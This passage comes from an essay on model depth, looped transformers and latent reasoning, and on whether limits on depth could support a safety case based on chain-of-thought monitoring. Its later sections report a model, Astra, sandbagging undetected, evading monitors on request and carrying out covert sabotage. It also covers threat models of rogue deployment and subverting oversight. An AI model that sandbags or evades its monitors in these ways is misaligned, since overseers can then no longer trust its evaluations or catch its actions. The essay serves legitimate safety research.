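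Brauer and colleagues also recovered the intermediate values from the hidden states alone in 82–94% of cases, using an automated procedure and a language model to interpret its output. The procedure didn't need the correct answers or extra training. But their tasks break down into a few simple values, and it's much harder to know what to look for in a hidden plan.

Filler tokens such as dots add positions but no depth. A dot goes back into the first layer like any other token, but it carries no result because it is always the same. The extra positions let the model do more in parallel, such as recalling tungsten's atomic number at one dot and carbon's at another.

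Filler might still help with serial problems. A model that has to recall both numbers at the same position may do it one after the other, because the two searches interfere with each other. If filler lets it recall them at the same time at separate positions, it could have more layers left for the sum. The filler would then reduce the depth the task needs, without adding depth to the model.

Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped most on a mostly serial task. A typical question sets one variable to 51, a second to twice the first minus 21, and asks for three times the second minus 79. The steps give 102, 81, 243 and 164, each depending on the one before. DeepSeek V3 answered 31% of these questions correctly without filler and 61% with it. In both cases the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers, but filler spread them over more positions. When the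 model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. With filler, then, the model was still computing the steps in one long pass up through its layers.

### Chains of arithmetic

LatentMathBench, a set of tests from September 2026, measures no-CoT capability in steps instead of minutes. Its creator had argued that if Astra's early loops could read what its late loops had stored, the hidden computation could grow with every token, and designed a task on which such a model could use this ability. The prompt gives starting values for a few variables, followed by randomly generated instructions, such as subtracting d from b or dividing c by b and rounding down. The instructions are listed in the order they apply, so the model could keep track of the values as it reads. The model must then give the value of one variable.

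At a 50% success rate, Astra could follow about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times as many as GPT-4.

The creator later found that on long lists with a single variable, Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing all the steps, because multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others. Repeatedly dividing a small number, for example, tends to give a result near zero. Two new versions avoid these operations: one uses only swaps, and the other uses addition, subtraction and XOR, which compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. All the models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

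Even without statistical tricks, the number of instructions overstates how many steps must happen in sequence. The example accompanying the original version has four variables and 20 instructions, but only 11 of the instructions affect the final answer, because later instructions overwrite the results of the others. The longest chain among those 11 has eight steps, so a model that could identify the relevant instructions would have a much shorter task.

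The new versions have shortcuts too, which follow from the results on circuits described earlier:

- **Swaps:** A model can combine these in pairs, like the cup shuffles, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds.
- **Addition, subtraction and XOR on one variable:** A model can work out the last binary digit at every step first. Adding an odd number flips this digit and adding an even number doesn't, so the model only has to count flips, which it can do in parallel. Once it knows the last digit everywhere, it also knows where each addition carries over, and it can find the second-to-last digit everywhere in the same way. For eight-digit binary numbers this takes about eight rounds, however long the list is.

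The original version is harder to shorten in this way. If it had only addition and subtraction, each instruction could be written as a small table of numbers, and a model could multiply the tables together in pairs. Division with rounding prevents this. The one-variable version with XOR is in principle no more serial than the swaps, though it removes the most obvious statistical tricks and the creator considers it the best test of purely serial calculation.

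Nobody has shown that Astra uses any of these shortcuts, and transformers have difficulty learning to count flips exactly. But the possibility of shortcuts changes what the results could mean. On a task with no shortcut, a model with twice the depth should manage at most about twice as many steps, if both models use their layers equally well. If a model can shorten the task by combining steps in pairs, a few more layers can allow many more steps. The small networks that Merrill and Sabharwal trained on permutations needed 4.8 more layers for each doubling of the length. At that rate, quadrupling Sol's horizon would take about ten extra layers, and making GPT-4's seven times as long would take about 14.

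### Better prediction, better mental arithmetic

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could instead make models better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought.

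draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the connection with perplexity and concludes that any improvement in it will make models harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Pretraining may explain the connection. A model has to predict every token in a single forward pass, and human writers often leave out their working. A textbook may go from one equation to the next without showing the algebra, and a news story may give a percentage without the division behind it. A model that can do these steps internally predicts the text better, so training rewards the kind of unwritten reasoning that no-CoT tests measure.

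But perplexity isn't really an alternative to depth as an explanation, because a deeper network is one way to lower it. Developers can also use more data, a wider network or looped layers, and over the years they have done several of these at once. We would expect perplexity to correlate strongly with no-CoT capability whichever of these mattered most. Comparing models with the same perplexity but different depths would be more informative.

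Pachocki and colleagues expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats its finding that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, and adds that the model could sometimes avoid detection when testers asked it to. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk might therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, the range of such tasks grows as models become able to do more without writing, so the risk could grow too.

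### Depth as a predictor

Sheffield and colleagues offer their measure of depth as a proxy for how much serial thinking a model can do without writing it out. If it is a good proxy for what models actually do, models with greater depth by this measure should also be more capable without chain of thought.

The horizon for mathematics done without writing has grown much faster than depth. Greenblatt's doubling time of nine months means the horizon grew about 2.5-fold a year. Sheffield and colleagues forecast that depth would grow by 22% a year, and most recent open models have grown more slowly than that. Depth alone could explain this trend only if the horizon rose as between the fourth and fifth power of depth, so that a model twice as deep could do problems more than 20 times as long.

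GPT-4 and Astra allow a more direct comparison, because LatentMathBench and Pachocki's statement about depth cover both models. If OpenAI counted depth in a reasonable way, it at most doubled, while the number of steps rose sevenfold.

Depth may still have contributed to the increase. As with the permutations, some abilities might grow exponentially with depth. Minutes of human time also don't measure serial work, so a fivefold increase in minutes might require only one or two more sequential steps. But the comparison shows that we can't use depth to estimate ability, or to decide which of two models is better at reasoning without writing.

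A fairer test would vary only the depth. The experiments with small networks in the last section come closest to this, and there extra layers helped a lot when a network had too few for the task. But networks of equal depth could still perform very differently, as the looped network and the ordinary one did on new combinations of facts.

### How much of the depth models use

An 80-layer model might have far more layers than its unwritten reasoning requires. If so, developers could improve that reasoning a great deal before depth limited it.

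DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, and even with filler it got four arithmetic steps in a row right only 61% of the time. That is about 15 layers per step, a rough measure of how efficiently it uses them. The small network that learned multi-hop questions needed roughly one layer per hop. The comparison is unfair to DeepSeek V3, which also has to understand the question and has learned many other things. But a large model that needed only five layers per step could do three times as many steps at the same depth.

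DeepSeek V3 must have had enough layers for the equation problems it solved only when given filler, as with Gemini 3 Pro's trivia questions.

Models also fail at tasks that need far fewer layers than the models have. In Allen-Zhu's tests, described in the last section, most models did little better than guessing on questions that needed two lookups in the prompt. In Huginn, the looped model with a variable number of passes, the hidden state for a token often stopped changing well before the last loop, so much of the model's nominal depth had no effect on that token.

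Depth is therefore best understood as an upper limit on the serial computation a model can do between visible tokens. Current models are probably well below that limit, which explains why depth predicts so little about what they can work out without writing. Two models with the same limit can differ for many other reasons, and one may improve for reasons unrelated to its depth.

### What could explain Astra

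Memorisation was Subramani's first guess for Astra's results in mathematics, since OpenAI might have trained it on the test problems. To check, Subramani wrote 24 new prompts, most of them chains of lookups, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and Sol. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one. In one series of questions, the model has to take the inventor after whom a capital's airport is named, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The versions differ in how they identify the capital:

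| How the question identifies the capital | Lookups in sequence | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the furthest downstream on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| As the furthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| As the furthest downstream on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Memorised answers can't explain this, or the results on LatentMathBench, which generates its tasks at random. Better knowledge of the individual facts doesn't explain the pattern either. The last version differs from the one above it only in requiring the model to know where Einstein was born, a very well-known fact, yet Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20%. Something seems to limit how many facts Astra can look up in a row, and Sol reaches that limit sooner.

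A wider network could do more computation in parallel, much as a model can when given filler tokens. But in Greenblatt's tests, filler lengthened the horizon by a factor of only about 1.3. If adding filler positions is a fair proxy for adding width, width alone is unlikely to explain an increase of threefold or more.

Better pretraining would explain why the tests found improvement across many kinds of task at once. It would also fit OpenAI's explanation that Astra is simply a more intelligent model. Subramani objects that this doesn't identify a mechanism, because something specific has to allow the model to do more lookups and operations in a row. Pretraining could supply that mechanism by teaching the model to use fewer layers for each step, but OpenAI has not published evidence that this happened in Astra.

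Subramani leans towards looping, which gives a model a second chance to look up facts stored in its early layers. This would make looping more useful for unwritten reasoning than the same number of ordinary layers, and the small looped network in the last section showed this advantage. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, is less concerned about looping as such. He points out that any extra layers add hidden computation before the next token, and that OpenAI would get the same effect by moving to a larger model, as from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol. He is right about the amount of computation, but his comparison leaves out the repeated access to facts.

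The most worrying explanation is that information in Astra can go from late loops to early ones through the cache, so its depth grows with the length of the text. The filler results count somewhat against this. If each token added more depth, 1,000 filler tokens would allow a far longer chain of serial steps than 100 would, and accuracy should keep rising. Astra's gain in mathematics was 9.5 percentage points with 100 tokens, 12.4 with 500 and 11.6 with 1,000. This pattern is more like what we would expect if Astra had run out of useful things to do in parallel. But the gains may also have leveled off because Astra never learned to reason over that much filler.

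Looping and better pretraining seem the most likely causes, and may well have worked together. OpenAI could separate their effects fairly easily, since Pachocki and colleagues have already compared models by perplexity and by architecture. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' no-CoT horizons relate to their perplexity. If developers also published each model's depth and whether it loops, outsiders could see how much depth contributes to the horizon among models that predict text equally well.

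## What does keeping a model shallow cost?

A developer can make a model better at hard problems by giving it more layers or loops, or by letting it write more before it answers. Both add serial steps, but only the extra writing lets people read the intermediate results. Some safety researchers therefore want developers to keep models fairly shallow and get the additional steps from longer chains of thought.

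The idea predates today's reasoning models. In 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight", which means having a model reason in text and checking the reasoning as well as the answer. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for agents built from language models that solve small, understandable tasks and pass on the results in readable form. If such agents work well, he argued, developers can reach any given level of ability with weaker individual models, which he thought less likely to deceive people. He also favoured process supervision, in which an overseer rewards sensible steps instead of whatever leads to a good result. One critic replied that pressure for short answers was already making models plan internally instead of in text.

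Developers have since trained reasoning models mostly by grading their results. Many safety researchers now advise against grading the written steps at all, because a model might learn to write steps that only look good. The preference for weaker models that write out more steps remains.

Liu and colleagues support part of this argument. They hold that hard problems need sequential steps, and that a network too shallow to take them may need exponentially more width instead. But their claims don't depend on whether the steps are visible. They list written reasoning and repeated layers as two ways to solve serial problems, and suggest that model designers may need recurrent structures.

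### Half the layers, twice the tokens

Suppose one model has 120 layers and writes 1,000 tokens, and another has 60 layers and writes 2,000. Both can do up to 120,000 layer-steps in sequence, but the second does half as many between one visible token and the next.

In the table, both models have hidden states of 8,192 numbers and process a prompt of 2,000 tokens. An ordinary layer of that width has about 12 × 8,192², or 805 million, parameters, and each parameter takes about two operations per token. The last column shows a 60-layer model wide enough to have as many parameters as the deep one.

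| | 120 layers, 1,000 tokens | 60 layers, 2,000 tokens | 60 wider layers, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque depth in layers | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Numbers in a hidden state | 8,192 | 8,192 | 11,585 |
| Parameters | 97 billion | 48 billion | 97 billion |
| Operations to read the prompt | 390 trillion | 190 trillion | 390 trillion |
| Operations to write the output | 190 trillion | 190 trillion | 390 trillion |
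| KV cache at the end | 12 GB | 8 GB | 11 GB |
| Most information the output can carry | 17,000 bits | 34,000 bits | 34,000 bits |

(The operations leave out the comparisons between positions in attention, which add between 2% and 6%. Many real models have smaller caches because their attention heads share keys and values.)

At equal width, the shallow model needs fewer operations than the deep one because it reads the prompt with half as many. Writing the output takes the same number, since the shallow model writes twice as many tokens with half the operations per token. The delay is about the same, since both models run 120,000 layers one after another to write their output. A wider shallow model needs twice as many operations for its output. It may also be slower, although a developer can speed up a wide layer by splitting it across more chips, which doesn't work for layers that must run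 in sequence. With either shallow model, a monitor has twice as much text to read.

The shallow model's output can carry more information in total, but the model has to reduce its results to a single token twice as often. In the deep model, layer 61 receives the full hidden state from layer 60, which is 131,072 bits at 16 bits per number. The shallow model can continue from layer 60 only by writing a token, which conveys at most 17 bits.

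### When the exchange fails

Whether this matters depends on how much information the next step needs. In the halve-or-triple game from the first section, the model only has to pass on one number, so text works well.

Counting layer-steps can underestimate how many tokens a shallower model needs, as it does for Rule 110, one of Liu and colleagues' examples of a serial problem. Rule 110 starts with a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. Eight simple rules determine each cell in the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. Suppose a model needs two layers to work out each row from the last, and has to give the value of a single cell 50 rows down. The 120-layer model can answer immediately. The 60-layer model gets only as far as row 30, and the answer depends on 41 cells in that row. If it writes one cell per token, it needs 41 tokens of working to replace the missing layers,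 whereas counting layer-steps would suggest one.

Xu and Sato proved this gap between written and latent thought in general. The ratio of two tokens to one is therefore a best case. It holds for long, narrow chains and gets worse when many results have to be carried forward together.

Writing also can't replace missing knowledge. *SMELT* (2026), a study of looped models, separates three quantities that a fair comparison should hold equal: total parameters, which determine how much a model can memorise; operations per token, which determine what it costs to train and run; and the KV cache, which limits how long a text it can handle. The 60-layer model of equal width has half the parameters, so it will know less, however long it writes. It could look facts up with a tool, or the developer could add experts instead of layers. A shallow model with many experts would keep most of the savings in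 the table, but not the saving in memory for weights.

### Smaller models that think for longer

The best direct evidence for the exchange comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by two orders of magnitude, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how well monitors could predict the models' behaviour at equal capability.

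A smaller model at higher effort could usually replace a large model at low effort, with similar capability and easier monitoring. However, the smaller model needs more computation to produce an answer, and the large model would get slightly better results if it were given the same extra computation. OpenAI calls this drawback a monitorability tax.

These models grew in both depth and width, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. OpenAI also didn't consider how long users would wait, and it measured capability on tasks that resembled those in training. The result is about large models at low effort. A developer that wants the highest capability would run its largest model at high effort, and a smaller model might be unable to match that at any length.

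*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that the plain version of the proposal will fail because training a small model to write out everything would take far more computation than training a larger one of similar ability. This is because reinforcement learning improves models much less efficiently than pretraining. The paper also suggests that a forward pass does some steps, such as recalling facts, with less computation than text would take. OpenAI's result doesn't settle the objection about training, since it compared the computation used to run the models.

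The same essay proposes letting a model stop at an early layer when the next token is easy to predict. A first version, built on a 28-layer model, added a component every five layers that decides whether to stop. The researchers then trained it at several settings and had GPT-5 score the coherence of its answers to 50 school mathematics problems:

| Setting | Tokens that stopped early | Layers saved on average | Coherence out of 10 |
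|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |
| Standard | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| Most cautious | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |

The savings are small, and the researchers had not yet shown that the method makes the model write out more of its reasoning. The method also leaves opaque serial depth unchanged, because opaque serial depth measures the longest path and any token can still use all 28 layers. To lower that depth, a developer would have to force every token to stop early.

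Models may not adjust how much they write when their depth changes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared Ouro models running four loops with the same models running eight. On most tasks, they wrote about the same number of tokens. The models were already trained, so they'd had no chance to learn to write less with more loops. A model trained at a different depth might behave differently, but someone who removes layers can't assume that the model will write out the missing steps.

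Longer reasoning may have a second benefit, which is to reduce a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, larger models had more of this control, but all models had less when they had to reason for longer. More post-training also reduced control, though OpenAI's later study of the whole training process found that reinforcement learning could increase it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found a similarly mixed relationship between capability and monitorability in small models. For Qwen3-4B, better performance was associated with lower monitorability in mathematics but higher monitorability in coding. The extra reinforcement learning that a shallow model needs could therefore make it easier or harder to monitor.

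### Deep and narrow, or shallow and wide

The third column of the table also raises the question of whether a model with fewer, wider layers does worse than a deep one with the same number of parameters. An influential 2020 study of scaling found that shape made little difference, but later results are mixed.

In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 36-layer model was consistently better than a 9-layer one, although both have 1.01 billion parameters and need the same number of operations. The report doesn't establish how much depth is enough.

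Fahim and Karim (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Depth Delusion*, based on 30 models. They measured loss, or prediction error, in nats. An increase of 0.12 nats raises perplexity by about 13%.

| Size | Better model | Loss | Deeper model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24 layers | 2.821 | 80 layers | 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 40 layers | 2.519 | 72 layers | 2.681 |
| 7 billion | 32 layers | 2.298 | 64 layers | 2.417 |

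Fahim and Karim give inconsistent parameter counts for the largest pair of models. By their own formula, the 64-layer model has 6.38 billion parameters and the 32-layer model has 6.86 billion, so the deeper model was 7% smaller. By the 2020 study's scaling law, this size difference accounts for only about 0.013 of the 0.119-nat gap in loss. A bigger concern is that they trained each model once and used the same learning rate for every shape, and that rate may have suited the shallower models better.

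They also propose that adding layers does harm beyond a depth of 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width. This formula implies that Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, should have had about 22. But it gives only 20 layers for their best 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32, and 19 for their best 3-billion-parameter model, which has 40. The formula is clearly wrong for models of this size, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

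At one billion parameters, the two sets of results are compatible. Models with 24 and 36 layers do well, while nine layers are too few and 80 are too many. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes one reason why each extra layer helps less than the last. In the usual design, each layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream grows and later layers change it by a smaller fraction, until the deepest layers do almost nothing. Designers have found ways to reduce this problem, and better ones would make deep models more attractive.

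A developer could therefore probably make a model somewhat shallower than usual without making its predictions much worse. Cutting the depth by a factor of four could worsen them a lot more, at least in small models. None of these studies tested whether longer written reasoning makes up for the loss.

Halving the depth may have a much larger effect on what a model can do without writing. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reports an estimate, based on open models, that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the no-CoT time horizon. By that estimate, going from 120 to 60 layers would shorten the horizon by a factor of about six. The people who made the estimate are not very confident in it, because deeper models also tend to differ in other ways, such as size and training. But a depth limit is meant to shorten the no-CoT horizon, and the model can make up for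 this by writing when a problem fits into text.

### What looping saves

Critics of written reasoning often recommend hidden loops instead. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that a chain of thought takes up more of the context as it grows, while extra loops don't lengthen the text. But each loop adds delay and cache entries, as *LoopCoder-v2* notes. If a 60-layer model runs its layers twice, its only advantage over a 120-layer model is having fewer weights.

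Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much looping gains from those fewer weights. They trained 116 models that all apply 20 layers per token. The first two and last two layers run once, and the 16 applications in between come from 16 different layers, or from eight, four or two layers that run repeatedly. They then fitted a formula for the size of an ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same data:

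effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop

Here r is the number of loops. The exponent would be 1 if looping a layer were as good as adding new ones, and 0 if looping were useless. For two loops, 2^0.46 is about 1.38. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a matching figure, along with the suggestion that OpenAI could make a looped model with 10 trillion parameters perform like an ordinary one with 13.8 trillion.

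That suggestion is incomplete. The factor of 1.38 applies only to the looped layers, so for Schwethelm and colleagues' own two-loop models, the gain over the whole network is about 1.25. The looped model also needs more computation. In their example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. At equal training computation, the looped models always did worse than ordinary ones, by 0.03–0.06 nats with two loops and 0.09–0.12 with eight.

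Better designs may close this gap. When Schwethelm and colleagues added parallel residual streams, the exponent rose to 0.65, which makes two loops worth a factor of 1.57. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports that its looped models beat ordinary ones of the same depth by 0.005 to 0.039 nats, with 40–56% of the parameters and the same amount of training data.

Loopie shows how looping can pay off commercially. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, acknowledge that a developer with extra computation has usually done better to add parameters than loops. They compared two models:

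- The ordinary model has 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion per token, and 48 layers.
- Loopie has 20 billion parameters, of which it uses 2 billion per token, and 27 somewhat wider layers. It runs each layer twice before moving on to the next.

By a rough formula, Loopie does 1.42 times as much computation per token as the ordinary model, but a training step took about the same time for both. Training keeps intermediate results from every layer in memory, and Loopie needs about 63% as much of this memory because it has fewer separate layers. Gao and colleagues used the freed memory to process twice as many sequences at once on each chip, which made better use of the hardware. Loopie's average score on eight benchmarks overtook the ordinary model's after about 600 billion training tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion.

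The comparison therefore holds training time equal, not computation, and the gain depends on memory being a bottleneck. Loopie applies 54 layers per token and the ordinary model applies 48, so a developer who gave up this kind of looping would lose an efficient design without making the model much shallower.

Looping seems to help reasoning more than knowledge. *Tying the Loop* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a few looped layers came close to a full stack of the same depth on reasoning tasks, with far fewer parameters. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that, at equal training computation, a model with 1.3 billion parameters and four or five loops matched one with 2.9 billion on two sets of reasoning problems but was worse overall. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) reports that looping twice lowered loss by 0.064 nats without adding parameters, nearly as much as doubling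 the number of layers.

This is fairly good news for the proposal to keep models shallow. Extra depth mainly improves reasoning, which a shallow model may be able to do in text instead. Knowledge depends more on the number of parameters, which a developer can increase without adding depth.

### Training the written steps away

A shallow model can still stop showing its work. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, demonstrated this with a simple procedure:

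1. Train a model to write out all the steps of a problem before the answer.
2. Remove the first few tokens of the working from the training examples and train the model further.
3. Keep removing tokens until only the question and the answer are left.

After training with this method, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out any working. The working had taken 246 tokens, and omitting it made the model 11 times as fast. A model trained from the start to answer directly got 0% of the answers right.

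The working had added about 2,950 layer-steps to the visible computation, and training removed all of them. The network had 12 layers before and after, so its opaque depth stayed the same. The measure that Sheffield and colleagues propose is designed not to reflect such training, so a developer who reported only opaque depth would show no change, even though a monitor would have lost everything it used to read.

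The depth limit didn't prevent this because multiplication doesn't need many serial steps. Threshold circuits can multiply numbers of any length at constant depth, and the network learned a method shallow enough to fit in its layers. With 11-digit numbers, the model had to write out some of the working, but it could skip enough to run four times as fast as with full working and still get more than 70% right.

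Word problems were harder to absorb. The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics:

| Model | Trained to answer directly | Written steps removed gradually | Written steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Mistral kept less than half of the benefit of writing, and Phi-3 kept almost none. A better method might preserve more, so these figures don't show each network's limit.

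Several later methods replace the written steps with hidden ones instead of removing them. *SIM-CoT* (2025) places its method in this group, alongside Coconut and CODI. The method trains each hidden step to correspond to a step of the written reasoning. Checking a model against a depth limit would reveal this change, but not the one that Deng and colleagues made.

Commercial pressure could have the same effect as Deng and colleagues' training. Companies usually charge for reasoning by the token, and users wait while the model writes. If a developer penalises long answers during reinforcement learning, a model that does a step internally gets a higher reward than one that writes it down. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length as one reason reinforcement learning might make models harder to monitor, although it saw no material decline in monitorability over two of its large training runs.

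Suppose a length penalty in training teaches a shallow model to give the same answers in 1,000 tokens instead of 2,000. Its opaque depth is still 60 layers, but it now writes only half of the text that was meant to replace the missing layers. A developer who limits depth for the sake of monitoring therefore also has to tolerate long answers in training and be willing to pay for them.

### Competition between developers

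How much a company would lose to its rivals by keeping its models shallow depends on how deep models would otherwise get, which at present seems to be not very deep. Ordinary scaling adds depth slowly, and Gao and colleagues found that the second loop helped most and that the benefit of further loops fell quickly. They chose two loops because more would have used computation that could go towards width or data. A limit somewhat above the depth of current models would therefore be only a small disadvantage for most developers.

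That could change as companies use more of their computation for reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a transformer processes all positions of a text in parallel, and a model that passes hidden states from one token to the next loses most of this parallelism. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its answers one token at a time anyway, so passing hidden states slows training relatively less than it does in pretraining. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises the possibility that this shift is why looped models are appearing now.

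Looping also makes a limit easier to abandon, because a company may be able to add loops to a finished model. Geiping and colleagues present this flexibility as the main attraction of their design. If a rival released a better product, the company could respond by adding loops within days.

If a company made its model deeper, customers would notice the improvement in the product but not the added depth. The dispute over Astra showed that outsiders can't work out a closed model's depth from its behaviour. A company that pays for longer written reasoning therefore can't check whether its competitors are doing the same unless they publish verifiable figures.

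## Could a safety case rest on a limit, and how low would it have to be?

A company that pays to keep its models shallow would want to claim that this makes them safer. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A particular harm takes a chain of at least k reasoning steps, each of which depends on the one before.
2. The system's opaque serial depth is at most d.
3. A computation of depth d can't carry out k such steps.
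4. A monitor reads everything that passes through text and recognises a harmful plan when it sees one.

If all of this is true, a model can't plan the harm without writing part of the plan down and getting caught.

Julian Schulz's *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* uses a similar structure but gives no figure for depth. A developer would have to show that its model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone, and that the chain of thought stays monitorable. Keeping it monitorable might require changes to training, or another model that translates hard-to-read reasoning into text a monitor can use. Schulz thinks a robust case of this kind will require significant technical advances. No developer appears to have published a safety case that rests on a depth limit.

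The claim about depth is much easier to support than the other three. Published figures are upper bounds, so a loose calculation errs on the safe side by overstating a model's depth.

### How many steps does a harm take?

Sheffield and colleagues give three examples of harms that seem to need a lot of serial thought: starting a rogue deployment inside the company, performing well in training to gain power later, and plotting to disempower humanity. They argue that a model can consider many strategies in parallel, but may then have to pick one and keep revising it. They accept that a model can do some bad things without much hidden reasoning, and only hope that many of the worrying ones need it.

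Nobody has measured k for any of these, and it is hard to see how anyone could. If testers watch a model plan an act of sabotage in 50 written steps, they learn that 50 steps are enough. The safety case needs evidence that some smaller number, say 30, is too few, and an experiment can't show that because someone may find a shorter way. Complexity theorists have the same difficulty proving lower bounds, even though their problems are precisely defined.

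For some harms k is clearly small. Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) mostly requires a decision to give a worse answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, found that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers told it to. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch Astra reliably if the model sandbagged covertly. Sandbagging also undermines the safety case, which depends on tests of what the model can do.

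A model also has to hide only the part of its plan that comes before oversight stops working. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* says its writer now thinks that subverting oversight takes less hidden reasoning than they had believed, a change that came after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

The number of steps also depends on what the model already knows. A chess player who has memorised an opening can play ten good moves without calculating, and a model that learned a strategy in training could likewise recall each step as needed. Sheffield and colleagues raise a version of this problem in which a shallow model trained on a much deeper model's outputs might pick up abilities it could never have worked out for itself, even though its own depth would seem acceptable. They want companies to disclose such training.

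One of OpenAI's tests gives a rough idea of how much a ready-made plan helps. Astra had to complete a coding task and secretly carry out sabotage. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Astra got past almost none of the monitors when it had no instructions for the sabotage, except in a setup that counted only the most urgent alerts. With a step-by-step guide it did better, though close monitoring of its actions still mostly stopped it.

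So a developer would have to make the argument separately for each harm, not for "catastrophe" in general, and use other safeguards wherever k is small or the model might already have learned what to do.

### From depth to steps

Suppose testers somehow establish that a harm takes 20 dependent steps. How shallow would a model have to be before it needed to write? The results from earlier sections give wildly different answers:

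| Evidence | Layers per step | Steps that fit into 80 layers | To force writing within 20 steps, keep the model below |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 on chained arithmetic | About 15 | 5 | 300 layers |
| Small networks on chained facts | About 1 | 80 | 20 layers |
| Small networks on shuffles, which they can combine in pairs | Fewer as the chain gets longer | At least 262,144 | 5 layers |

(The 80 steps for chained facts are an extrapolation from networks with at most 12 layers. The 262,144 comes from a network that Merrill and Sabharwal constructed by hand, and the 5 layers from the formula they fitted to trained ones.)

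The figure for DeepSeek V3 describes only what that model has learned so far, though a developer would like to use it because it comes from a large model that people use. Better training could bring a model of the same depth closer to one layer per step, and a safety case that assumed 15 would then be wrong.

Whether the shuffles are a fair comparison depends on the harm. Networks can combine shuffles in pairs because there are only 120 possible results. A similar shortcut works for a plan if each stage has only a few possible outcomes. For example, a model might work out in parallel what to do if a login succeeds and what to do if it fails. The shortcut is useless if each stage can end in millions of relevantly different ways. Real plans probably include both kinds of stage, and nobody seems to have studied the mix.

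### Where people have drawn the line

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has been asking experts in circuit complexity about this kind of argument. In a post quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he wrote that the experts so far agree that a bound on depth has to be "*very low*" to achieve much. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The essay's writer assumes that he means layers, since every large model already performs far more than a hundred elementary operations in sequence.

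The table supports Irving's view. A limit of 5 or 20 layers would give a safety case some support even for a well-trained model, but it would rule out nearly every language model in use. Even Gemma 3 1B, which is tiny by current standards, has 26 layers.

At the other extreme, Fabien Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts* defines an AI as having "text bottlenecks" if no path of more than 100,000 serial operations avoids text while it generates an answer. The count includes only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, at four per layer. A GPT-3 forward pass has about 400, so a model could do the equivalent of 250 such passes in a row without writing anything and still meet the definition. For the 80-layer model, the limit is about 312 passes, or 2.2 million steps by Sheffield and colleagues' method of counting.

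Roger used the number to define a term for a betting market on how future AIs would think, not to propose a safety limit. He points out that a neuron that takes a millisecond to fire could perform 100,000 operations in 100 seconds. Neurons and matrix multiplications are very different, but a person can plan quite a lot in 100 seconds.

Other people have suggested figures in between. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Mowshowitz quotes, isn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but thinks a slippery slope towards many loops would be very bad. According to the essay on Astra, twice GPT-4's depth probably isn't enough to devise a robust strategy against oversight, but 10 or 20 times might be.

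| Who | Where the line falls | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Roger | About 250 passes of GPT-3 | To settle a forecasting question |
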